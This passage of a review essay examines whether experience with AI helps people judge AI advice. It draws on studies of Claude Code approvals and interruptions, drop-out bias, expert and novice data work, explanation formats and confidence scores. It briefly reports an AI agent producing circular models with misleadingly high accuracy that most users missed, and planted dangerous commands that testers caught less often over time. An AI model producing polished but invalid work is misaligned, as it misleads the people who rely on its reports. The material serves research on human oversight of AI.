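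The rate at which people changed their answers does not show how well they told right advice from wrong, and it includes rounds in which the recommendation matched their first answer. Horowitz and Kahn do report one measure that separates right advice from wrong. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rather than introduced one rose from about 50% at low levels of AI background to nearly 70% at high levels.

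That is the closest any of these surveys comes to showing that people with more AI background are better at telling good advice from bad, but the measure counts only changes of answer, so it leaves out the good advice people rejected and the bad advice they resisted. It also depends on how often their first answers were wrong. When half the advice is right and there are only two possible answers, someone who changes their answer at every disagreement will get a score equal to the share of their first answers that were wrong, so a person who was wrong 70% of the time would score 70%. Discrimination scores for each level of AI background would separate better judgement from worse first answers.

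## What people do with AI at work and in study

Survey answers depend on what people remember and are willing to report. Companies that run AI systems can see what their users do, such as how often they let the AI act without asking first. Researchers have also watched professionals work with AI and interviewed students about why they use it. These studies show everyday reliance more directly than surveys do, but most have no record of when the AI was right.

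### Approvals and interruptions in a coding tool

Claude Code is an AI agent, meaning that it can take actions such as editing files and running programs as well as answer questions. Its maker, Anthropic, originally set it to ask for permission before each action. Users could turn on automatic approval, and could interrupt Claude while it worked. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how this supervision changed as users gained experience.

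People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn is one stretch of work, ending when Claude finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

Automatic approval and interruptions can easily increase together, even though they may seem like opposite trends. Suppose Claude is about to delete the wrong folder. A user who approves each step can refuse when Claude asks and has no need to interrupt, but a user with automatic approval has to notice the problem and stop Claude. Someone who moves from the first style to the second will interrupt more, even if they object to Claude's actions as often as before.

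This change of style probably doesn't explain the whole rise. For it to do so, the interruption rate would have to stay at about 1% when users approve each step and about 21% when approval is automatic, since the overall rate rose from 5% to 9% while automatic sessions went from 20% to 40% of the total. Such a wide gap is possible, but it seems more likely that experienced users also interrupt more for other reasons. Anthropic suggests that they may be attempting harder tasks, which need more human input.

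Interrupting a larger share of turns may not mean supervising more closely, because turns can differ in length. If a new user's typical turn contains 10 actions and an experienced user's contains 20, a new user who interrupts 5% of turns makes 0.5 interruptions per 100 actions, while an experienced user who interrupts 9% makes 0.45.

Anthropic takes the two trends together as a sign that experienced users actively monitor Claude and step in when it matters. If so, their trust would be better calibrated from one action to the next. But the published figures don't show which turns contained mistakes, and users with the same interruption rate can differ widely in how well they discriminate between good and bad work. Suppose Claude makes mistakes in 10 of 100 turns and a user interrupts 9 turns. If all nine contain mistakes, the user accepts all of the good work and 10% of the bad, so discrimination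 is 90 percentage points. If the user interrupts at random, they accept about 91% of both, and discrimination is zero.

Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step alone. Only the first category clearly involves corrections, and it also includes cases where the user had left something out of the request. The breakdown combines users of all experience levels, so it doesn't show whether corrections account for the rise in interruptions.

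Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell instead, from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same period, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this decline as good news too, and it may well be, since a better model needs less correction. But if a rise and a fall can both be good signs, the number of interventions is weak evidence of users' judgement.

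Users may lose less oversight than it seems when they stop approving each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of proposed plans, and paid testers caught about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default on several of its subscription plans, so new users on those plans no longer start by approving each action.

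### Users who leave

The figures for experienced users cover only people who kept using Claude Code and who signed up after 19 September 2025, five months before Anthropic published the study. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged at least about five a day. These experienced users were therefore also frequent users, and they may have differed from occasional users from the start.

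Selective drop-out can make a group appear to change even when none of its members do. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 new users always choose automatic approval and 800 never do. If 160 of the first group and 240 of the second reach 750 sessions, the share of users choosing automatic approval rises from 20% to 40%, though nobody has become more trusting. This would require people who choose automatic approval to be nearly three times as likely to stay, so drop-out is unlikely to explain the whole rise, but a smaller difference could explain part of it.

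The same problem affects evidence that experienced users get better results. In its March *Economic Index* report, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. Conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed in the longer-standing group. The gap was about 3 points among people doing the same narrowly defined tasks, and about 4 when Anthropic also accounted for the model, country and type of use.

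These adjustments account for differences between tasks, but not all differences between people. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 80% of conversations and the other half in 60%, for an average of 70%. If 80% of the first group and 40% of the second are still using Claude six months later, those who remain will average about 73%, a gap of about 3 points without any learning. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't observe people who have stopped using Claude, and that early adopters may have been more technical. It could separate learning from these effects by following the same people over time and comparing the early conversations of those who stayed and those who left.

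The study also measures success by Claude's own assessment of the conversation. A user who accepts a wrong answer and leaves satisfied could count as a success, so the measure may miss the cases that matter for over-reliance.

People who had used the Claude chatbot for longer were less likely than newer users to hand over a whole task with a single instruction, and more likely to work through it in several rounds. In Claude Code, experienced users gave the AI more freedom. The findings don't contradict each other, because the products and measures differ, but they are evidence against a general rule that people delegate more as they gain experience.

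Drop-out could make people's judgement look better or worse than it is. In the updating model described earlier, users who notice every error end up with a lower opinion of the AI than those who notice one in five. If the observant users leave, the remaining long-term users will be worse than average at spotting errors. But people who miss errors may suffer the consequences and give up on AI, so that the more observant users remain.

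### Relying on AI without trusting it

People who keep using AI do not necessarily trust it. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight computer science graduate students as the students compared human-written and AI-written explanations of electrical engineering. The students generally trusted teaching assistants more than AI, but often avoided asking them for help because they were afraid of looking incompetent or didn't want to bother them. They used AI heavily because it was private and always available. One student explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option," despite considering AI terrible at maths.

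This suggests one reason why a bad experience with AI may lower trust without reducing use. A student who finds a mistake at 2 AM still has nobody else to ask. Eight interviews can't show how common this is. Reliance here also meant turning to AI for help, not accepting what it says. One student knew that AI made mistakes and valued being able to check its answers in private. Such a student could use AI every day and still reject much of its advice.

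Records of ordinary conversations also show that people often change what AI gives them, especially when more is at stake. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. People used the output without changes in 21% of conversations about private, easily reversible tasks, compared with 13% of those about high-stakes tasks such as contracts. Conversations about high-stakes tasks were also nearly twice as long (12.4 turns compared with 6.5).

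More caution when the stakes are higher is sensible, but these figures don't show whether people changed the parts that were wrong. High-stakes documents may also need more rewriting because they have to fit a particular case. An AI system classified the conversations, and the researchers checked its work by hand on only ten conversations for each attribute, the same ones they had used to refine its instructions. The data don't follow individual users, so they can't show whether people become more selective with experience.

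### Experts and novices using the same agent

Watching people work can show how they deal with a known error. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company the same AI agent and 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company. The participants were data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers, and they said what they were thinking as they worked.

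The instructions pointed out that the data didn't record who had left, so participants needed a reasonable substitute. Without guidance, the agent tended to define leavers using the same information it then used to predict them. If it labels everyone who works short hours as a leaver, for example, it can predict that label from working hours almost perfectly. The result is a polished report with an accuracy of 90% or more, even though the agent has learned nothing about who leaves.

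Ma and colleagues classed eight participants as experts and twelve as novices, based mainly on their knowledge of data science rather than their experience with AI. But the expertise score also partly reflected AI use, since 7 of its 28 questions were about how often people used AI for data-science work. Expertise also correlated at 0.51 with trust in delegating to AI. All of these measures were self-ratings.

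Experts more often explored the data themselves, divided the problem into parts and told the agent which method to use, while novices more often pasted in the instructions and let the agent decide. The table shows how participants reviewed the agent's work, except for one who declined to build anything. Completeness is how much of the required work was in the notebook, the document containing the code and results. Validity is how well the notebook avoided errors of reasoning.

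| Way of reviewing | Experts | Novices | Average completeness | Average validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked over the result superficially | 3 | 6 | 79% | 52% |
| Asked the agent questions | 1 | 5 | 46% | 53% |
| Criticised and redirected the work | 4 | 0 | 16% | 62% |

Only experts criticised and redirected the agent's work, and they finished the least. Ma and colleagues also tested how well participants understood what they had made. The seven people with the best understanding had notebooks that were 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for the other eleven who could be scored. Two designers handed in complete notebooks but couldn't explain how their models worked.

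The trade-off may be smaller in ordinary work. The company had given job applicants several days for this task, and careful participants might have caught up if they had had more time. The scoring may also exaggerate the trade-off, since someone who has built very little has less to explain. One data scientist got full marks for understanding with a notebook that was 12.5% complete.

Expertise gave little protection against the circular definition. Of the 15 participants who built a model, 4 of the 6 experts and 7 of the 9 novices submitted one that contained it, and none of those 11 noticed. The two people who spotted or deliberately avoided the problem were both expert data scientists, so expertise may be necessary for catching this kind of error, but it wasn't enough. One expert who understood nothing of his finished model had handed the work to several agents and run out of time to review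 it.

Participants who trusted AI more beforehand were much more confident in their results afterwards (a correlation of 0.68), but their notebooks were no more complete or valid. With only 20 participants, the study could have missed a moderate relation between trust and notebook quality.

Novices also tended to delegate more to AI than they had reported. Before the task, participants rated how they usually divide work between themselves and AI, and the researchers later rated what they did on the same scale. Seven of the twelve novices were less involved than they had said, and none were more involved. Among the experts, three were less involved and five were more. The novices may have described their usual work accurately but behaved differently on an unfamiliar task. Still, surveys that ask people how much they rely on AI could underestimate reliance most among those who know least about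 the subject.

### Whose trust grows with use

Experience could make over-reliance worse if trust grows fastest among people who are worst at working with AI. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *When AI performs, what remains?*, a review of how generative AI affects people's skills, and describe it as untested. It is based on a result from *CollabSkill* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers paid 93 American freelancers to complete realistic tasks from their own occupations with AI agents. The researchers randomly paired them with agents, and an automated system graded the work from 0 to 100.

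To estimate each worker's skill, they treated every grade as a sum:

grade = agent's contribution + worker's contribution + chance

Someone who gets good grades with several different agents receives a high skill estimate. This estimate could reflect knowledge of AI, domain knowledge or effort, because each would improve the work whichever agent the person used.

Before and after the tasks, participants rated how much they trusted AI agents to complete tasks accurately without human oversight. Average trust rose by 1.03 points in the less skilled half and by 0.16 points in the more skilled half, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.028).

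The bigger rise in trust among less skilled workers may be justified. The researchers also had the agents do the same tasks alone, with instructions written by an AI researcher. Workers in the bottom quarter for skill beat the agent working alone in 27% of comparisons, while those in the top quarter beat it in 74%. If the agent usually does better without them, less skilled workers have good reason to trust it more to work without oversight. The comparison is imperfect, because the researchers estimated skill from the same grades used in these comparisons, and most people don't have an AI researcher to write their instructions. But it shows that less skilled users' judgment of the agent can become more accurate as their trust grows.

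Less skilled workers may also have had more to learn, since skill correlated at 0.30 with how familiar people said they were with LLMs before the study. People with little familiarity probably hold their initial beliefs less firmly, and in the updating model the same evidence changes such beliefs more. Shao and colleagues interpret the correlation as showing that practical experience drives skill, but self-rated familiarity is a weak measure of experience, and skilled people may simply have started using LLMs earlier.

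Drop-out is a concern here too, because only people who finished all five tasks received the second questionnaire, and 17 of the 93 participants did not complete both. Some may have left because the agents frustrated them. If all 17 belonged in the less skilled half, the average rise in trust in that half would still have been about 0.71 points if their trust hadn't changed, and about 0.40 if it had fallen by one point. So drop-out could have exaggerated the difference between the halves, but it probably did not create it.

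The study also supports the earlier doubts about counting interruptions. The number of messages people sent barely correlated with their grade (0.05), while the number of good practices in those messages, such as clarifying the goal, correlated at 0.26.

### Long use and the ability to catch errors

Months of use could also change the domain knowledge that people need to judge AI. Riva and colleagues describe a study of doctors who began to use AI routinely to detect growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors later worked without it, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they began using it. The AI was not generative, and because the study was observational, the drop may have had another cause.

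In a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers, AI improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers' drafts. On a later task without AI, the benefit was concentrated among senior lawyers, and junior lawyers showed no average gain. If knowledge of a subject helps people catch errors, the junior lawyers' experience with AI may have done little to prepare them to catch errors in AI drafts.

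## Knowledge of AI and the demand for detailed explanations

Explanations could supply some of the knowledge that people need to catch an AI's errors. If a chatbot gives its reasons for recommending a laptop, a student can check the reasons as well as the laptop. Whether people who know a lot about AI should get longer explanations than beginners depends on who wants a detailed explanation, who reads it, and whose decisions it improves. These may not be the same people. The student might ask for a full explanation, skim it and choose no better than before.

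An invented example shows the main options. Suppose the chatbot recommends a laptop that costs 850 euros.

| Kind of explanation | What the student sees |
|---|---|
| Short reason | "It has enough memory for editing video and fits your budget." |
| Detailed reason | "You edit video, so I gave most weight to memory, then battery life, then price. Of the laptops under 900 euros with 32 GB of memory, this one runs longest on a charge. At 1.9 kg, it is heavier than most." |
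| List of sources | Links to the manufacturer's specifications, two reviews and a shop's price page |
| Statement of uncertainty | "I'm sure about the memory and price, but less sure about the battery, because reviewers measured anything from 7 to 11 hours." |

The detailed reason gives the student more claims to check, but it helps only if the student checks one or already knows enough to doubt one. A student who does not know how much memory video editing requires may just find the longer answer more convincing. Sources let the student check claims without that knowledge, but opening them takes time. The statement of uncertainty identifies the part most likely to be wrong, but only if the chatbot is less accurate where it sounds less sure.

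Most experiments on explanations have used systems simpler than chatbots, which sort cases into two groups. The explanations show which facts counted most towards a prediction, such as a student's grades. Researchers call this feature importance. Findings about these explanations may not apply to explanations written by a chatbot.

### Who wants more detail

Nizette, Hammedi and colleagues (2024) found in *Why should I trust you?* that longer explanations worked better for consumers than short ones. They had expected the opposite, because long explanations can overload people who aren't experts. In their first experiment, 249 people entered health details on a website and received a recommended wellness plan. Some saw a 55-word explanation that listed the main factors behind the recommendation, and others saw a 120-word version that also described the calculation. People who saw the longer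 version rated their understanding of the system about a quarter of a standard deviation higher and felt slightly more reassured. They did not report feeling more tired.

In a second experiment, with 235 people and car insurance, the short and long explanations differed more in length (53 words versus 398), and they appeared either automatically or only when people pressed a button. The table shows participants' average ratings of their own understanding, on a scale from 1 to 5.

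| | Short explanation | Long explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Appeared automatically | 3.62 | 3.88 |
| Appeared on request | 3.64 | 3.59 |

Length mattered only when the explanation appeared automatically. The researchers had expected people who controlled the display to understand more, but they didn't. A simple reason is that people who had to press a button to see the explanation could skip it, and its length could not affect those who skipped it.

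These ratings are weak evidence that people understood anything better. Both companies were fictitious, and their websites only appeared to analyse the data, so participants were rating their understanding of a calculation that never took place. There was also no way to tell whether a recommended plan was a good choice. The experiments do show that people feel better informed when they see more information. In written answers, some participants also said they wanted detail to know how the service used their data, which is reasonable whether or not the detail improves their decisions.

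Only about 14% of these participants in the first experiment and 20% in the second rated their knowledge of AI as poor or terrible. Some earlier evidence suggests that people who know more want more detail. *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching* (Wazzan, Wright and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Kühl in which experienced users of recommendation systems needed detailed explanations before they would trust and follow the advice. It also cites work in which people with high AI literacy preferred technical explanations and people with low literacy preferred simpler ones.

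*See, trust, and interact* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern, although it studied labels on AI content. In its eye-tracking experiment, 60 students at a high school in Henan, China, saw social media replies written by AI bots and news posts with AI-generated images. One group saw no labels, a second saw simple ones such as "Image is AI-generated", and a third saw more detailed ones. The detailed label for bots included a line that appeared under the cursor: "Powered by a large language model to enable automated responses." The one for images included a note that the AI had learned from many images and a request to judge carefully.

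Simple labels made students trust the bots more but the news posts less. Detailed labels had no clear effect on trust in the bots, but they made students less willing to share the news. On news posts, students also looked at the marked areas longer with simple labels (2.8 seconds on average) than without labels (2.5 seconds) or with detailed ones (2.3 seconds).

Chen and colleagues report that light internet users benefited most from simple labels and heavy users from detailed ones. The benefit was mostly a rise in general trust in AI, which is an improvement only if that trust was too low before. The study measured weekly time on the internet, not use of AI, and a student can spend hours on videos and games without learning anything about chatbots.

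For each step up in internet time, the simple label's effect on trust, compared with no label, fell by 1.87 points, while the detailed label's advantage over the simple one rose by 1.39 points. If both figures come from the same model, the detailed label's effect compared with no label changed by −0.48 points per step, so it did not grow with internet time. This suggests that the detailed label looked better among heavy users only because the simple label worked much less well for them. With 54 usable questionnaires divided among three groups, even this could be chance. On the news posts, the researchers also cannot separate the effect of detail from that of the request to judge carefully.

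Which explanations the general public prefers may have little to do with detail. In 2025, the Ad Council, an American non-profit that runs public-service advertising, worked with Google on a survey of more than 1,500 people in the United States. *Calibrating Trustworthiness in GenAI* (Woodruff, Feldmann and Thompson-Kuhn, 2026) states that one aim was to learn which explanations and statements inside an app people find most helpful. The Ad Council's *GenAI Study* reports that the best-performing ones included information about user feedback and product improvement, and mentioned limitations without overemphasising them.

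About half of the respondents trusted generative AI's output to some extent, and most acknowledged that mistakes were common. People who already know this may like a balanced statement, but it won't help them decide whether a particular answer is wrong. The student learns nothing about the laptop's battery from being told that a company uses feedback to improve its chatbot. The survey measured which statements respondents liked overall, so it doesn't show whether experienced users want something different.

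### Who reads the explanation

Many people barely look at explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2025) analysed data from 283 people who predicted which university students would drop out, a task the researchers used again in their later study of trust. All participants followed a two-step workflow. One group saw no explanation, while the others saw feature importance as coloured highlighting in the table of student data, as a bar chart or as text.

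In 45% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's answer and explanation. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation to choose the plainly wrong option. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction.

The results suggested that these participants were taking the task seriously, though Spillner and colleagues had at first suspected otherwise. Participants were right 65.5% of the time on their own and 72.3% after seeing the AI's answer, and those who decided quickly did no worse. Final decisions were right 75% of the time when made in under two seconds and 67% of the time when they took more than 20 seconds, probably because people hesitated over harder cases.

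The hidden instruction was also in the easiest case, where every participant who saw it had already chosen the same answer as the AI. People generally spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them. This is partly sensible, because the AI was right in 11 of 15 cases. If its errors were unrelated to the participants' errors, an answer they agreed on would be right about 84% of the time. But about one agreed answer in six would still be wrong, and people are least likely to read an explanation that might reveal the error when the AI agrees with them.

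Having used AI before made almost no difference to how long people took. People with experience took an estimated 2% longer, though the data are compatible with anything from 20% less time to 30% more. The format of the explanation mattered far more. Compared with no explanation, final decisions took about twice as long with highlighting, three times as long with a bar chart and four times as long with text. All three formats contained the same kind of information, so much of the extra time may just be the time it takes to read a paragraph.

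Knowing more about AI may even make people open explanations less often. Wazzan and colleagues asked 54 people on an American college campus to identify hotels from photographs, using a search tool built for investigators of human trafficking. The tool returned similar images, and half the participants could open a heat map showing which parts of two images the AI had matched. The researchers measured AI literacy by asking participants to describe how reverse image search works and judging their answers, a measure that is harder to inflate than a self-rating.

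More literate participants did better at the task but used the heat maps less. They worked through the highest-ranked images and opened a heat map to confirm a match, while less literate participants searched more exhaustively. Seven of the 26 people who had access to the heat maps and completed most of the tasks never opened one.

This behaviour makes sense if people who know how such a tool works also know what a heat map leaves out. In one of the researchers' examples, the map highlights the decorative cloths on two hotel beds, but their stripes differ and the pictures come from different hotels. The map correctly shows why the AI rated the rooms as similar, but the user still has to compare the stripes.

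### How AI training affects what people see in an explanation

People with a background in AI can also overestimate what an explanation tells them. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) showed three robots to people with and without such a background. The robots crossed a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. One gave reasons for its actions in ordinary language, one described its actions without reasons, and one displayed the numbers it used to choose its actions, which were estimates of how useful each action would be. The highest number shows which action the robot will take, but not why that action is good.

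All three robots made the same moves and reached the food, so any difference in how people rated them came from the explanations. Both groups trusted the numbers more than was warranted, for different reasons, and people with an AI background did so more. Their training may have taught them that numbers like these matter. The numbers do matter to someone repairing the robot, but they aren't evidence that it is acting well. Participants only watched and rated the robots, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have followed a bad recommendation.

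The most direct test of AI literacy alongside different types of explanation in a recommender was in recruitment. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, showed 410 human-resources managers in Germany a dashboard that ranked job applicants. Every manager first saw a version without explanations, then one with a randomly assigned addition: the features that mattered most for each applicant, a "what if" statement (such as how many more years of experience would put someone first), or the general criteria for the ranking.

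All three additions raised managers' ratings of the dashboard by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The increases were statistically significant among managers who rated their own AI literacy as medium or high, but not among those who rated it as low. Kalff and Simbeck conclude that people need some knowledge of AI to benefit. That conclusion is weakly supported, because the low-literacy managers' ratings mostly rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points too, and only about 30 of them saw each kind of explanation. Every manager saw the plain version first, so some of the improvement may come from the contrast.

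The managers' actual understanding mostly did not improve. They judged five statements about each dashboard by answering "yes", "no" or "you can't tell". The only clear gain was among managers with high self-rated literacy, whose average rose from 1.98 correct answers to 3.35 when they were shown the important features. The average went from 2.70 to 2.48 for managers with low literacy and from 2.75 to 2.95 for those with medium literacy, changes that could easily be due to chance.

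This result may show that knowledgeable people make better use of explanations, or that the self-described experts were overconfident at first. Their score on the plain dashboard was oddly low, barely above the 1.67 correct answers expected from random guessing and worse than everyone else's. If "you can't tell" was often the right answer for a dashboard that explained so little, people who thought they could tell would have lost points. Once the dashboard showed more information, a definite answer would more often have been right, so their scores could have risen without any improvement in judgement.

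### Whose decisions improve

The Bremen analysis is unusual because it reports results for right and wrong advice separately, broken down by format and past experience with AI. The next table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer when it disagreed with their own.

| Participants and format | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Discrimination (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
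| No AI experience, all formats | 51% | 40% | 11 |
| AI experience, all formats | 47% | 32% | 15 |
| No AI experience, text | 77% | 73% | 3 |
| AI experience, text | 51% | 37% | 14 |
| AI experience, bar chart | 53% | 59% | −6 |

Text explanations led people without AI experience to accept nearly all recommendations, right or wrong. Their odds of switching were about 6.5 times higher with text than with no explanation, compared with about 1.8 times higher for people with AI experience. This difference was statistically significant, though the estimates are very imprecise. It suggests that long written explanations are most persuasive to people without AI experience, although the usual assumption is that they should get short ones.

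It is less clear that experience helps people *use* explanations. With a bar chart showing the same kind of information as the text, experienced participants followed wrong advice more often than right advice. If they had judged the content of the text well, they should have done about as well with the chart. The breakdown by right and wrong advice is only descriptive, and some of these percentages probably rest on few cases. The text and bar-chart groups also took part in a later round with a different AI model, so comparisons with the other formats may partly reflect the model. Spillner and colleagues ask whether experienced people interpret explanations better or are just more sceptical. The figures for all formats fit a mix of the two, since experienced people switched less often to both right and wrong advice.

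In the hotel experiment, access to heat maps affected neither accuracy nor confidence overall, but among more literate participants, those with access were less confident than those without. Wazzan and colleagues excluded the seven people with access who never opened a heat map, but they couldn't exclude similar people from the group without access. If some of the seven were skilled users who saw no need for help, excluding them made the heat maps look less useful than they were. Only 19 people remained in the group with heat maps, too few to say much about how literacy changed the heat maps' effect.

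Explanations may also help and harm the same person. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether used cars were worth more than $15,000. All of them received advice from an AI, which explained its estimates to about half of them. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent were, other things equal, less likely to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. But they also considered the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with accepting more wrong advice. The researchers found no comparable effects on switching to right advice.

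Both effects could occur in the laptop example. A detailed explanation might reveal that the chatbot has assumed the student edits video when the student only writes essays. It might also make the chatbot seem so thorough that the student stops checking its advice. Matschak and colleagues randomised only whether people saw explanations, not how transparent or competent the AI seemed to them, so the links between those beliefs and behaviour are correlations. A common cause may lead people both to trust AI more and to see it as transparent. Evidence elsewhere on whether explanations affect decision performance is also inconsistent, according to Haag (2026) in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*.

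### Need for cognition

Some people enjoy hard thinking more than others, a trait that psychologists call need for cognition and measure by questionnaire. People with more of this trait seem likely to want detailed explanations and to use them well. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, tested whether they use them well by combining data from two experiments, in which 242 people decided on loan or job applications with an AI's advice. Some participants saw which facts about the applicant had affected the advice, while others saw a summary of the AI's general rules.

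When the AI was right, explanations of the particular case raised the odds of a right decision by 46%, and a display showing that the AI was highly confident nearly tripled them. When the AI was wrong and unsure, the explanations were associated with less over-reliance among people with a low need for cognition and more among people with a high need for cognition. Cau and Spano suggest that people who enjoy thinking may engage with the explanation so deeply that they find ways to justify the AI's mistake.

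This reversal rests on only 133 decisions and a p-value of 0.041, so it may not replicate. Need for cognition mattered less in two earlier analyses of the same experiments. One found that it had no overall effect on accuracy, and the other found that people who scored higher were more confident but no less prone to over-reliance. These results don't show that detailed explanations are safe for people who like to think. If the reversal is real, the people most likely to ask for detail could also be the most easily misled by detailed but wrong reasons.

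### The case against fitting explanations to people

Before chatbots, researchers interested in personalised explanations had studied how personality affects people's use of explanations in music recommenders and tutoring systems. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) doubt that such differences matter enough to tailor explanations to them. They asked 149 people to review internet comments that an AI had classed as toxic or harmless, with the words that most influenced its decision highlighted. Participants then rated their trust in the system and their understanding of it, and took a test on how it worked.

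Nimmo and colleagues found that previous experience with AI was unrelated to any outcome. It correlated at −0.03 with trust, −0.04 with engagement, 0.09 with how well people thought they understood the system and 0.01 with how well they actually understood it. Of the characteristics measured, only age and openness to new ideas predicted actual understanding, which was slightly worse among older and more open people. The researchers conclude that ordinary users may be much more alike than different, and question efforts to personalise explanations in fine detail.

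We can learn little about experts from their study, because hardly any took part. Participants rated their AI experience from 0 to 10. The average was 3.2, and nobody chose a number above 6. Comparing people at 2 with people at 4 could easily miss a difference between beginners and specialists.

A more basic limitation is that everyone saw the same kind of explanation. Personalisation makes sense if the best explanation differs from person to person, which can be true even when everyone does equally well with one version. Suppose beginners and experts both make 60% of decisions correctly with a short explanation, but with a detailed one beginners fall to 50% and experts rise to 70%. A study that used only the short version would find that expertise made no difference, even though beginners do better with the short version and experts with the detailed one.

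To find out, researchers would have to randomise the amount of detail and compare its effect on people who know more and less about AI. None of the experiments described here did this with a recommender built on a language model. Kalff and Simbeck came closest, but they varied the kind of explanation more than its length and relied on self-rated AI literacy. The sample size required may be one obstacle. Detecting that detail helps experts 10 points more than beginners takes about four times as many participants as detecting that it helps everyone by 10 points, because researchers must compare two differences, each measured on half the sample.

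### Is a stated preference a good reason to choose detail?

People are poor judges of whether an explanation helped them. In the study by Nimmo and colleagues, people's ratings of their own understanding of the system had almost no correlation with their test scores (0.01), but did correlate with trust (0.20). They rated their understanding with a single question, which weakens any correlation, but the managers in Germany showed a similar gap. They preferred the dashboards with explanations, though most of them understood those no better than the dashboards without. Spillner and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which subjective ratings of an AI system did not predict how well people made decisions with it.

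A preference stated in advance is probably even less informative, because people who ask for a detailed explanation imagine one that is accurate and that they will read. The Bremen participants often spent only seconds on their explanations, and the text that was most persuasive to inexperienced people barely helped them tell right advice from wrong.

Preferences still matter for other reasons. An explanation can't improve decisions if nobody opens it, so designers need to know what people are willing to read. People may also want to know how a service uses their health data even if the answer wouldn't change their choice. These are good reasons to offer detail to anyone who asks, but they don't justify assuming that detail helps them judge the advice better, or that people who know more about AI can safely be given a more persuasive case for the advice.

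## Designing recommenders for users with different experience

Besides changing a shopping assistant's explanations, the company that builds it can show how confident the assistant is in each recommendation, make customers pause before they buy, or treat different customers differently. Some of these measures may help customers tell good recommendations from bad ones. Others may only make customers accept more or fewer recommendations, good and bad alike, which can still help someone who trusts the assistant far too much or too little.

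### Confidence scores

A confidence score is a system's estimate of the chance that its answer is right. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants followed a two-step workflow and saw answers from a simulated AI, each labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The AI was right on half the puzzles. Its advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label matched whether the answer was right (high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one), but by only 2 points when the label was misleading.

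The researchers call these two kinds of case calibrated and miscalibrated, and conclude that AI systems need well-calibrated confidence scores. But every participant saw both kinds from the same AI, so the experiment didn't compare a well-calibrated system with a poorly calibrated one. A well-calibrated system that reports 90% confidence is still wrong one time in ten, and by this definition each of those errors would count as miscalibrated. The confidence label matched whether the AI was right on 8 of the 15 puzzles where it was high or low, little better than chance. The experiment does show that people follow the label whether it is accurate or misleading. Misleading labels also had little room to lower people's accuracy, since people in a pilot study solved only about 26% of the puzzles alone.

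When an AI is always overconfident, people seem to accept more of its advice, right or wrong. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people followed a well-calibrated AI 57% of the time and an overconfident one 70% of the time. Misuse, or following wrong advice, rose from 28% to 41%. Both rates rose by about 13 points, as they would if people accepted more advice whether or not it was right. Only 26% of participants noticed that the AI was overconfident.

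Exaggerated confidence can sometimes help, though. Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* describes research in which people made better decisions with uncalibrated advice, perhaps because they give little weight to an adviser who sounds only fairly sure. This need not conflict with the puzzle experiment, where the misleading labels showed high confidence for wrong answers and low confidence for right ones. A system that reports 75% when it should report 60%, and 95% when it should report 80%, still gives higher scores to the answers that are more likely to be right.

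People can learn to correct distorted confidence scores if they find out which answers were wrong. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people play 50 rounds of a game. In each round, participants watched coloured dots for a second, saw which colour the AI thought had the most dots and how confident it was, and judged whether the AI was right. They then learned the correct answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence score could help. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four AIs, each right half the time. The table shows discrimination in percentage points, counting a judgement that the AI was right as acceptance.

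| AI's confidence scores | First 10 rounds | Last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24 | 72 |
| Too high | 10 | 73 |
| Too low | 24 | 76 |
| Reversed (more confident when wrong) | −17 | 38 |

Li and Steyvers model this learning with two numbers, *b* and *w*. If *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is the chance that the person thinks the AI is right, then:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

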